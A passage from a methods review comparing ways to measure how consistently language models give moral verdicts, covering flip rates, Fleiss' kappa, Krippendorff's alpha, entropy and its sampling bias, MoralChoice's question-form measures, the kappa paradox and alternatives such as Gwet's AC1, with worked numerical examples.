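| Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Model A has a slightly lower flip rate, but its verdict mix gives it a much lower kappa. Two of its verdicts picked at random from the whole table differ only 24% of the time, so a flip rate of 9.5% is a large part of the total variation. If Model A were as steady on each dilemma but leaned towards "wrong" on half of them instead of 90%, its kappa would be 0.81.

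If the two verdicts are scored as 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong", kappa is also the proportion of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between dilemmas. The rest comes from differences between runs on the same dilemma. For Model B, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.20 lies between dilemmas, so kappa is 0.8. Statisticians call this proportion the intraclass correlation, and *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) shows that alpha equals it under a standard statistical model.

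Alpha and the intraclass correlation are also close in practice. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models simulate the answers of 340 survey respondents to two questions, ten times each. Alpha (in its version for ordered answers) and the intraclass correlation never differed by more than 0.008. GPT-5.4-mini had alphas of 0.60 and 0.77 on the two questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both. Claude and Gemini therefore gave nearly the same answer for a given respondent every time, and different answers for different respondents. The questions were not moral dilemmas, but the results show that current models can score close to 1.

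Kappa depends on the whole table, so its value reflects the set of dilemmas as well as the model. Suppose a model answers "wrong" 90% of the time on each of 50 dilemmas about theft, and 10% of the time on each of 50 dilemmas about white lies. Within either set, kappa is zero, because the model is equally likely to answer "wrong" on every dilemma. For all 100 dilemmas together, kappa is 0.64, because the verdict now depends strongly on whether the dilemma is about theft or a white lie. The flip rate is 18% in all three calculations. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) makes the general point for alpha that the score for a whole set is not an average of the scores for its parts.

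Statisticians disagree about whether this dependence is a flaw. Moons and Vandervieren report Kilem Gwet's objection that the usual formula for expected agreement treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random, which Gwet considers an unacceptable premise. Gwet's alternative coefficient, AC1, computes expected agreement differently. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the subjects are all very similar. Their reply seems right if the aim is to tell cases apart, as in medical diagnosis. But whether one person would get the same advice twice does not depend on the other dilemmas in the test set, so the flip rate is more informative for that purpose.

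### One set of answers, 81% and 0.56

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of score for the same moral verdicts. The models are long superseded, but the figures still help show how the scores relate. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save, such as a boy or an elderly man. To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of the opening sentence, then ran Llama 3 8B and 70B on them in 14 languages at temperature zero.

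Two paraphrases led to the same choice 81% of the time, so the pairwise flip rate was 19%. The average Fleiss' kappa was 0.56. If only two verdicts were possible, we can calculate the verdict mix from these figures. Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so the expected disagreement is 0.19/(1 − 0.56) = 0.43. Two verdicts drawn at random differ 43% of the time when the mix is about 68 to 32.

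This estimate is only approximate, because the published kappa is an average over pairs of paraphrases. Jin and colleagues also report an F1 score of 78%, which supports the estimate. The F1 for a verdict is roughly the share of cases given that verdict under one paraphrase that receive it again under another. With a 68/32 mix and 19% flips, F1 would be 86% for the common verdict and 70% for the rare one, an average of 78%.

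The mix also depends on how a researcher labels the choices. "Wrong" means the same thing in every dilemma, but a choice between two groups has no natural label. A researcher could record whether the model saved the larger group, the younger group, or the group listed first. Relabelling the choices in some scenarios doesn't change which answers flip, but it can change the mix and therefore kappa. If the labels had produced an even mix, the same 81% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.62. When the labels are arbitrary, researchers could assign them at random for each dilemma. The mix would then be close to even, and kappa would be roughly one minus twice the flip rate, so it would provide no information beyond the flip rate.

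Neither figure shows how the flips were distributed. Jin and colleagues also report that at least four of the five paraphrases agreed on 75.9% of the scenarios, so the other 24.1% must have split three to two. Combined with the 81% pairwise agreement, this implies that about 65% of scenarios were unanimous and 11% split four to one. Three-to-two splits were about twice as common as four-to-one splits, the ratio that coin tosses produce. The published figures would fit a model that always gave the same answer on about 61% of the scenarios and tossed a coin on the other 39%, which is Model B's pattern with more coin tosses. Other patterns could produce the same numbers, especially since the results combine two models and 14 languages.

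### Alpha for repeated runs of model judges

*Rating Roulette* applied alpha to repeated runs of the same prompt. Three open models each graded the same texts three times on several benchmarks. In SummaC, the model labels a summary as factually consistent or inconsistent with an article. In MT-Bench, it picks which of two chatbots gave better answers, or declares a tie.

| Model | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
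|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On SummaC, the models with higher alpha were also more accurate. From lowest alpha to highest, a single run of each model matched the human labels 59%, 70% and 79% of the time, after adjusting for the unequal numbers of consistent and inconsistent summaries. We would expect this if alpha measures how well a verdict tells items apart, though this is only three models. Extra runs made no significant difference to alpha but would have raised the non-unanimity rate, which is one reason to prefer alpha when studies use different numbers of runs.

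On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same answer in all three runs on 61.3% of cases, so at most 74% of pairs of runs agreed. Alpha for the same runs was 0.56.

The formula in the paper's appendix uses the squared share of each verdict and omits the small-sample term. For unordered verdicts, as in SummaC, the result is therefore Fleiss' kappa under another name. With more than 15,000 verdicts per model, the omission makes a negligible difference.

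*Rating Roulette* also reports that human judges on MT-Bench had an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of only 0.478. The paper concludes that accuracy exaggerates agreement because it includes agreement by chance. That is probably true, but accuracy here is also the rate at which judges match the majority human vote, while alpha compares individual judges with each other. Matching a majority is easier, as with reference flip rates, so some of the gap would remain even without correction for chance.

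Alpha can also be hard to interpret when the columns come from several models. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models labelled each argument three times. Each model gave the same label in all three runs on 81% to 89% of arguments, and alpha over all nine labels was 0.712. That figure combines each model's variation between runs with stable differences between the models, so it does not measure any single model's consistency.

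### The labels "moderate" and "substantial"

Jin and colleagues call their kappa of 0.56 moderate, following a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sets it beside a later version by Altman:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
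| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

The boundaries have no statistical basis. According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical studies, Landis and Koch described them as an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper. Researchers also apply them loosely. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged which action was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas. The study describes kappas of 0.32 to 0.36 as moderate, but they are only fair on Landis and Koch's scale.

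Even careful use of the scale can mislead, because the same amount of agreement can get very different labels. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) shows that 88% agreement can give a kappa of 0.18 or 0.77, depending on the mix of verdicts. In the trolley test, an even mix instead of 68/32 would have moved the models' label from moderate to substantial with the same flips. Models A and B have almost equal flip rates but fall at opposite ends of the substantial range.

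*Rating Roulette* uses a stricter standard, treating an alpha of 0.8 as the accepted threshold for good agreement. Such thresholds help researchers decide whether human labels are reliable enough to use as data. They don't establish how often a model can acceptably reverse its moral advice, which depends on what people do with the advice. A flip rate that is tolerable in a discussion of white lies may be far too high in a hospital.

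James describes a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace fixed cutoffs with benchmarks from repeated studies. For moral consistency, the natural benchmark would be how consistently people answer the same dilemmas, with the same options, on two occasions. Researchers without such data can still report the flip rate and verdict mix beside kappa, so that readers can see whether a low kappa comes from frequent flips or from a set of dilemmas that nearly all received the same verdict.

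## Entropy: how spread out the verdicts are

Entropy, unlike kappa, can be calculated for a single dilemma. It is zero if the model always gives the same verdict and highest if every verdict is equally likely. Much of the work that applies it to moral dilemmas follows Scherrer and colleagues, who also found a way to separate the spread caused by chance from that caused by the question's wording.

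### The entropy of one dilemma

Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, give the standard formula, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For a dilemma with verdict shares p₁, p₂ and so on,

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. If a model answers "wrong" 95% of the time and "not wrong" 5% of the time, the two terms are 0.070 and 0.216, so the entropy is 0.286 bits. A 50/50 split gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum for two possible verdicts. Some researchers use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the same verdicts get a lower number.

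The formula is an average of surprise. A verdict with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), which is 0.07 bits for the common verdict in the 95/5 split and 4.3 bits for the rare one. The pairwise flip rate is also an average over verdicts, but it charges each verdict 1 − p, the chance that another run would disagree with it. That charge can never exceed 1. When a verdict's probability falls from 5% to 1%, its charge in the flip rate barely changes (0.95 to 0.99), while its surprise rises from 4.3 to 6.6 bits. Entropy therefore counts rare deviations more heavily:

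| Split | Entropy (bits) | Pairwise flip rate | Flip rate as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 32% | 64% |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 18% | 36% |
| 95/5 | 0.29 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 99/1 | 0.08 | 2.0% | 4% |

The difference is enough to distinguish the two invented models. Model A splits 95/5 on every dilemma, so its average entropy is 0.286 bits. Model B has an entropy of 1 bit on 20 dilemmas and zero on the other 80, so its average is 0.20 bits. Model B is clearly steadier by this measure, although its pairwise flip rate is slightly higher than Model A's.

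Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, object that entropy gives rare deviations too much weight, since it is about half its maximum when only one of nine answers disagrees. In that case entropy is 0.50 bits, while 22% of pairs of answers differ. Their objection seems right if the score is meant to measure how often users will get conflicting advice. Entropy is more useful for detecting that a model is not fully settled, because even an occasional deviation raises it visibly.

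### Six ways to ask the same question

Each dilemma in Scherrer and colleagues' MoralChoice collection describes a situation and two possible actions. In one, a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life, and the model must refuse or assist.

The researchers asked about each dilemma in six forms. One template labels the actions A and B and asks for a letter. Another asks the model to repeat its preferred action word for word, and the third asks whether it prefers one action over the other, yes or no. Each template appears with the actions in both orders. At a temperature of 1, the researchers collected ten replies per form for ambiguous dilemmas and five for clear-cut ones, which makes 60 or 30 replies per dilemma. They then computed these measures:

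| Measure | Calculation for one dilemma |
|---|---|
| Action likelihood | The probability that the model chooses an action under one form, estimated by its share of the replies |
| Marginal action likelihood | The average of the action likelihoods over all six forms |
| Marginal action entropy | The entropy of the averaged likelihoods |
| QF-E (average question-form-specific action entropy) | The entropy within each form, averaged over the forms |
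| QF-C (question-form consistency) | One minus the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence between the forms |

The last measure, the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, reflects how far the forms' likelihoods lie from their average. For each form, one multiplies every action's likelihood by the logarithm of its ratio to that action's average likelihood across the forms, then adds up the results. The divergence is the mean of these sums over the forms. It is zero if every form produces the same likelihoods.

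The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so each form's sum splits into two parts. The part with the form's own likelihoods is minus that form's entropy, and its mean over the forms is minus QF-E. The other part contains the logarithms of the average likelihoods, which are the same for every form. Taking the mean replaces each form's likelihoods with the average ones, so this part becomes the marginal entropy. The divergence is therefore the marginal entropy minus QF-E, or

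marginal action entropy = QF-E + (1 − QF-C).

Suppose a model splits 90/10 under one wording and 50/50 under another. The average split is 70/30, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The two wordings have entropies of 0.47 and 1 bit, which average to a QF-E of 0.73. The remaining 0.15 bits come from the change of wording, so QF-C is 0.85.

Scherrer and colleagues used this split to explain why six small models had high marginal entropy even on clear-cut dilemmas. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were fairly certain within each question form but gave different answers under different forms. The researchers read the replies and traced the differences to the order of the options and to the templates. The other three models, from Google and BigScience, were uncertain under every form. All six are long obsolete, but the example shows that marginal entropy alone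 can't distinguish a model that is sensitive to wording from one that is uncertain throughout.

### Opposite verdicts and coin tosses

Two extreme models, each given the same dilemma in two wordings, show what each part of the sum measures. The *opposite-verdicts model* always answers "wrong" to one wording and always "not wrong" to the other. The *coin-tosser* gives each verdict half the time, whichever wording it is given.

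| | Opposite-verdicts model | Coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal action entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| QF-E | 0 | 1 bit |
| QF-C | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that two runs differ, same wording | 0% | 50% |
| Chance that two runs differ, different wordings | 100% | 50% |

Marginal entropy is the same for both models, because each verdict makes up half of each model's total. The opposite-verdicts model gets the worst possible QF-C score, while the coin-tosser gets a perfect one even though its answers are random. This is because QF-C measures whether the wording changes the *probabilities* of the verdicts, and the coin-tosser's probabilities never change.

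Scherrer and colleagues account for this by plotting QF-C against QF-E and marking where a model that chooses at random would fall, in the corner for consistent but uncertain models. But someone might still quote QF-C alone as a consistency score, which would not show that a person who asks the coin-tossing model the same question twice has an even chance of getting contradictory advice.

A model that always picks the first option is a realistic example of opposite verdicts. Each action comes first in three of the six MoralChoice forms, so the model's verdicts would split evenly and its QF-C would be 0. Even a model that always gives one verdict under five forms and always gives the opposite one under the sixth has a divergence of 0.65 bits and a QF-C of 0.35, well below the 0.6 that Scherrer and colleagues chose as the threshold for consistency.

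They also set a threshold for certainty, a QF-E of 0.7 bits, which they describe as roughly an 80/20 split. This is correct for a single dilemma, but a model could also average 0.7 bits by splitting its verdicts 50/50 on 70% of dilemmas and giving the same verdict every time on the rest.

### Is spread on a balanced dilemma a fault?

Marginal entropy combines the spread of verdicts within each question form and the spread that comes from changing the form. The part that comes from changing the form is hard to defend, because the order in which a prompt lists two actions has no bearing on whether to assist in a suicide. Only the spread within a form could reflect uncertainty about the dilemma itself.

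Spread-out verdicts can reasonably be read as a sign that a model finds the options evenly matched. The MoralChoice prompts instructed models to reply only with one of the options and not to open with phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that finds two actions evenly matched can show this only by varying its choice. Scherrer and colleagues also found greater spread on ambiguous dilemmas, which fits this reading.

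*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* added irrelevant material to the ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, which changed the probability of an action by between 10% and 21% on average, depending on the model. If the spread came from weighing the two actions, irrelevant text should not change it much. At least some of the uncertainty therefore looks more like a weakly held position than a considered judgment that the case is close.

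Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found something similar with their Reddit conflicts. They measured entropy over repeated runs of 200 unedited posts and divided it by its maximum for five verdicts, so that it ran from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. They then checked whether posts with higher entropy were more likely to get a different verdict after an edit. To keep the two measurements separate, they computed entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. The correlation ranged from 0.23 (GPT-4.1) to 0.49 (DeepSeek). Their statistical model predicted a flip 15–25% of the time at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% of the time at 0.4.

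Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that edits change the verdict in cases that are already ambiguous. That is plausible, but part of the correlation is automatic, because posts with high entropy also have a higher noise floor. Entropy still identifies the dilemmas on which advice is unreliable, whatever the reason for the spread.

Newer models waver less on ambiguous dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put 302 of them to 22 models, with the same six forms and ten replies per form. Each dilemma pits a moral rule, such as "do not kill", against some reason to break it. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below one half, and for most providers the newer releases followed the rules more firmly than the older ones, often with a median below 0.25. (A probability of 0.25 still has an entropy of 0.81 bits,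 which shows how slowly entropy falls as a preference becomes clear.)

Lower entropy does not make these models harder to sway. Sauter and Schirmer added context that could matter morally, such as making the anonymous hostages the narrator's family. Most of the average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule, and models that firmly favoured the rule at first moved about as far as the others. Some movement may be appropriate, since people also shifted in the researchers' survey.

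Entropy alone cannot show whether a model is uncertain about the right cases. One test is to compare the model's answers with people's. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and sorted both the human and the model answers into rule-following, ambiguous and rule-breaking. Even the best-matching model from each of six providers fell into the same class as the people on only 35% to 65% of these dilemmas. The figures are rough because there were so few dilemmas, but they give little reason to think that models are undecided where people are.

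### A related divergence for value-laden questions

Moore and colleagues used a measure closely related to QF-C on more than 8,000 questions about topics such as euthanasia and women's rights. For most of their tests, they read the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters instead of sampling verdicts, then compared these distributions across paraphrases, translations and related questions. They defined the centroid as the distribution with the smallest average Jensen-Shannon divergence from all the others, and averaged the divergences from it. QF-C is nearly the same but uses the plain average of the distributions instead of the centroid.

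They preferred this to taking the entropy of the model's top answers, because top answers don't show how confident the model was. If a model favours "yes" by 51 to 49 under one paraphrase and "no" by 51 to 49 under another, its two top answers have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if it had been certain of each answer. But the divergence between the two distributions is almost zero.

Moore and colleagues state that their measure has a maximum of about 0.46 when there are two possible answers. Their formula gives 0.31 bits for a model that switches completely between two opposite answers, and the square root of that value in nats is about 0.46. The same calculation reproduces their maximum of 0.56 for three answers. Their scores are therefore probably square roots, which makes small inconsistencies look larger, so they are not directly comparable with one minus QF-C.

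On this scale, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for related questions on euthanasia, close to the worst possible score, and about 0 on women's rights. Its average over the controversial US topics was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are at least as consistent as people, but the comparison favours the models. The participants answered yes or no, so a torn person whose answers varied counted as inconsistent, while a model that gave probabilities of 50/50 every time counted as perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency and report that the gap shrinks when they use entropy for both.

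They do not say whether inconsistency is good or bad, and note that a model meant to represent a varied population should perhaps change its answers.

### Marginal action entropy in a 2025 study

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) needed to know what models believed before asking them to debate subjective questions. Two thirds of the questions came from MoralChoice. They sent each prompt six times and sorted the replies into the two answers and a third category for refusals to take a stance. They call their score marginal action entropy, but it is the entropy within one form because they repeated a single wording. The score is in nats, with a maximum of 1.10.

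| Model | Average entropy (nats) | Highest on any question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0106 | 0.6365 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0119 | 0.6365 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0124 | 0.4506 |
| o3 | 0.0207 | 1.0114 |

Six runs can produce only a few different entropies, so the split of replies can be worked out from these figures. A question where one reply of six differs has an entropy of 0.4506 nats, which is GPT-4o's maximum. GPT-4o's average is exactly what 4 such questions out of 145 would produce if all the others were unanimous. The highest value for o3 corresponds to a question on which it gave one answer three times, another twice and the third once. By the same arithmetic, each of the four models seems to have departed from its usual answer in between four and eight of its 870 replies. Carro and colleagues say that Claude and Gemini were the most self-consistent, but that ranking depends on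 only a few replies.

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions and discarded every one on which any of the models changed its stance after a paraphrase, which left 145. The published averages fit that smaller set, so they probably describe only questions that had passed a consistency test. They show that these models reliably repeated their answers on such questions, but they are weak evidence of how consistent the models are on moral dilemmas in general.

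### Why a few runs make entropy too low

All these figures come from a limited number of runs, so entropy computed directly from the observed shares is too low on average. Arora and colleagues prove this and credit George Miller with making the point in 1955. The observed shares are right on average, but they scatter around the true ones. Because the entropy curve bends downwards, this scatter makes the average computed entropy lower than the true entropy.

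The effect is easiest to see for a fair coin toss, whose true entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible for two outcomes. Any sample that doesn't split evenly has a lower entropy. Three runs are unanimous a quarter of the time, with an entropy of zero, and split two to one otherwise, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average is therefore 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.69 bits. With five runs, it rises to 0.83 bits. By contrast, the pairwise flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, averages exactly 50% for any number of runs.

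The bias can change how models compare:

| Runs per dilemma | Coin toss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.169 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.212 | 0.185 |
| True value | 1 | 0.286 | 0.200 |

With three runs, Model A appears slightly steadier than Model B, although its true entropy is over 40% higher. Model A's rare verdicts often don't appear in so few runs, which lowers its measured entropy. With three runs and two possible verdicts, entropy also adds no information to a flip rate, because a model's average entropy is always 0.918 times its non-unanimity rate.

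Statisticians have proposed many corrections. The simplest, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2n) nats to the estimate, where n is the number of runs and K is the number of different verdicts that appear. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses the example of five replies from a language model. If two different answers appear, the correction is 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits.

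Researchers have to decide what K counts. Arora and colleagues define it as the number of possible verdicts, while *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) counts only those that appear in the sample. For three coin tosses, counting the observed verdicts raises the expected entropy from 0.69 to 0.87 bits. Counting the possible ones raises it to 0.93 but adds 0.24 bits to every unanimous row, so a model that never changes its verdict would appear inconsistent. Counting observed verdicts seems safer for a consistency test, where many rows are unanimous.

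More elaborate methods exist, but McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general and that reducing the bias can make individual estimates more erratic. They also report that studies of uncertainty in language models typically use only about ten samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed on real model answers, grouped by meaning, that the usual estimate is too low at practical sample sizes.

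The bias also affects QF-C, because the divergence is a difference between two entropies estimated from different numbers of replies. Arora and colleagues show that replacing the usual entropy estimate with a better one nearly halved the association measured in a linguistic study that also subtracted one entropy from another.

MoralChoice estimates the entropy within a form from five or ten replies and the marginal entropy from 30 or 60, so the marginal entropy is much less biased. With ten replies per form, the coin-tosser would have an expected QF-E of 0.92 bits and an expected marginal entropy of 0.99, so its QF-C would be about 0.94 instead of the true value of 1. With five replies per form, its QF-C would fall to about 0.86. An uncertain model therefore looks sensitive to wording even when it is not. The effect is larger on the clear-cut dilemmas, for which Scherrer and colleagues collected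 half as many replies. The error is too small to push the coin-tosser below their threshold of 0.6, but it could easily account for a difference of a few hundredths between two models.

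## When one verdict dominates

Some models give nearly every dilemma the same verdict, either because the test set consists mostly of clear wrongs or because the model leans towards blame whatever the case. Kappa and alpha can then fall to zero or below even though the model rarely changes its answer. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect, now known as the kappa paradox, in 1990. Statisticians still disagree about whether the low score is an error or a correct result. Flip rates and entropy have the opposite weakness. They tend to fall as verdicts become more lopsided, which makes the model look more consistent even if its verdict has nothing to do with the dilemma.

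### The same flips, a lower kappa

Suppose three models each answer 100 dilemmas twice, and each gives two different verdicts on exactly 10 of them. The pairwise flip rate is 10% for all three. They differ only in how the other 90 dilemmas divide between "wrong" and "not wrong":

| Verdict mix | "Wrong" twice | "Not wrong" twice | One of each | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 |
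| 90/10 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 95/5 | 90 | 0 | 10 | −0.05 |

Alpha is within 0.01 of kappa in every row.

Kappa is one minus the ratio of the flip rate to the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from anywhere in the table differ. That chance is 50% for the 50/50 mix, 18% for 90/10 and 9.5% for 95/5. A flip rate of 10% is therefore a fifth of the rate expected from random drawing for the 50/50 mix, more than half of it for 90/10, and slightly above it for 95/5.

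The same 10 flips matter more when "not wrong" is rare, because they make up more of the evidence about when the model returns it. With the 50/50 mix, when one run returns "not wrong", the other run does too 90% of the time. With the 90/10 mix, this repeat rate is only 50%, since 10 of the 20 "not wrong" verdicts are on dilemmas where the other run returned "wrong". With the 95/5 mix, it is zero. When there are two possible verdicts, kappa is the repeat rate minus the verdict's overall share, divided by one minus that share. For the 90/10 mix, that is (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.44.

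If the two runs repeat an identical prompt, kappa cannot stay negative as the sample grows. With a 95/5 mix of verdicts, the long-run flip rate between independent repeats cannot exceed 9.5%, the rate for a model that ignores the dilemma altogether, and at that rate kappa is zero. A kappa of −0.05 therefore either arose by chance in a small sample or indicates that the two runs used different wordings that tend to reverse the rarer verdict.

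The medical article *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives a similar comparison. In both of its examples, two rheumatologists agree in 38 of 46 cases on whether a disease has progressed. Kappa is 0.63 when 37% of their judgments are "progression", but works out at about 0.45 when 80% are.

### An audit with 98% agreement and a kappa of zero

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran into the paradox when two reviewers checked 100 of their rewritten Reddit conflicts. The columns in this case are people, but the arithmetic is the same as for two runs of a model. The reviewers answered yes or no to five questions:

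| Question | Agreement | "Yes" from each reviewer | Cohen's kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the core conflict intact? | 100% | 100 and 100 | – | 1.00 |
| Did the intended feature change? | 98% | 100 and 98 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Did anything else change? | 75% | 19 and 8 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Is the text coherent? | 96% | 99 and 95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Does it pass overall? | 94% | 99 and 95 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

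On the intended feature, one reviewer answered yes all 100 times and the other 98 times. Cohen's expected agreement is 1.00 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02 = 0.98. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Alpha pools the 200 answers, two of which are no. Two answers drawn from this pool without replacement differ with probability 2 × (198/200) × (2/199) = 0.0199. The observed disagreement is 0.02, so alpha is 1 − 0.02/0.0199 = −0.005, which rounds to the published −0.01.

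Cohen's kappa is always zero when one set of verdicts never varies and the other does, no matter how often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason.

The last two rows of the audit have the same totals, 99 yeses and 95, but kappa is 0.32 for coherence and −0.02 for the overall question. The difference comes from a single rewrite. On coherence, the second reviewer's five rejections included the only text that the first reviewer rejected, but on the overall question they didn't. When one answer is this rare, changing a single case can change kappa sharply. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports a kappa of −0.11 for a rating on which two annotators gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. A sample of 14 items would fit those figures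 if one annotator gave the rarer score to two items and the other gave it to a third.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low kappa values in their audit to the kappa paradox. This explains the rows with 94% to 98% agreement, but not the result for unintended changes. One reviewer reported such changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and their 75% agreement implies that only one rewrite was on both lists. Two people who picked 19 and 8 rewrites at random would share 1.5 on average. The reviewers agreed on most of the texts only because both usually answered no, so the low kappa correctly reflects agreement no better than chance.

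The first row of the audit is the limiting case, in which every answer is the same. Observed and expected agreement are then both 1, and the formula for kappa gives 0/0. Alpha is undefined for the same reason, so the 1.00 published for that row must be a convention. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's average alpha over the five questions is 0.24, but it would be 0.05 without that row. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) uses the opposite convention, reporting a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models they scored.

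A language model that always answers "wrong" could appear in one study with a kappa of 1, in another with a kappa of 0, and in a third with a dash. Its flip rates and entropy are all zero, the best possible values. The dash seems the best choice, since kappa can't be calculated from these data. Researchers who average kappa over several sets of dilemmas should say how many sets they left out.

### Alpha across three kinds of argument

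In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, where three language models labelled each argument three times, the possible labels were inference, analogy, contradiction, case analysis and none of these. Alpha over all nine labels was lowest in the two genres where inference dominated:

| Genre | Arguments | Mostly labelled inference | Alpha | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 627 | 56.5% | 0.748 | 86% |
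| Law | 400 | 83.5% | 0.551 | 87% |
| Everyday reasoning | 99 | 93.9% | 0.582 | 95% |

The study reports that raw agreement was highest in the genres with the lowest alphas, and that alpha alone would therefore make them look less reliably labelled. The last column is a rough estimate of that agreement, calculated from alpha and the label shares. For everyday reasoning, two labels drawn at random from the whole genre would differ about 11.6% of the time. An alpha of 0.582 means that two labels of the same argument differed 41.8% as often, or about 5% of the time. The true agreement is probably a little lower in all three genres, because the published shares count only the most common of each argument's nine labels, which makes the mix look more lopsided than it was.

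Lopsidedness does not fully explain the alpha values. Inference was less dominant in law than in everyday reasoning, but alpha was slightly lower in law. The estimates suggest that labels of the same argument differed more than twice as often in law as in everyday reasoning.

The researchers also considered whether the models chose inference by default when nothing else stood out. If so, the models should have been less confident in that label. The models rated their confidence in it at 2.93 out of 3 on average, about the same as for case analysis (2.94). This is some evidence that they weren't choosing inference out of uncertainty, but a model with a fixed habit of answering "inference" could also report high confidence.

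### Two replacements for kappa

Statisticians have proposed coefficients that stay high when one answer dominates. Both of those described here keep kappa's formula but calculate expected agreement differently.

The simpler coefficient, *S*, sets expected agreement at one divided by the number of options, whatever the verdict mix. Bennett and colleagues introduced it in 1954. Later statisticians arrived at the same coefficient, so it also appears as the G-index, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and, for two options, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). With two options, expected agreement is always 0.5 and *S* is one minus twice the pairwise flip rate, so a flip rate of 10% gives 0.80 for any verdict mix. Since *S* then adds no information to the flip rate, there is little reason to report both.

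The other replacement is Kilem Gwet's AC1. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them answers at random, and that only an unknown part of the ratings is random. Expected agreement should then be the probability that a pair of ratings includes a random one, multiplied by the probability that such a pair agrees. With two options, Gwet takes the second probability to be one half.

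Nobody can observe which ratings were random, so Gwet estimates the first factor from the verdict mix. If a share p of all verdicts are "wrong", the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is the variance of the verdicts divided by its maximum. It is 1 for an even mix and 0 if every verdict is the same. Multiplying by one half gives AC1's expected agreement, 2p(1 − p). For a 95/5 mix this is 0.095, and with a flip rate of 10%,

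AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

For two verdicts, as Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out, AC1's expected agreement is exactly one minus that of Fleiss' kappa. The two coefficients therefore move in opposite directions as the mix changes. These are the values when the flip rate stays at 10%:

| Verdict mix | Fleiss' kappa | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
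| 70/30 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 90/10 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 95/5 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

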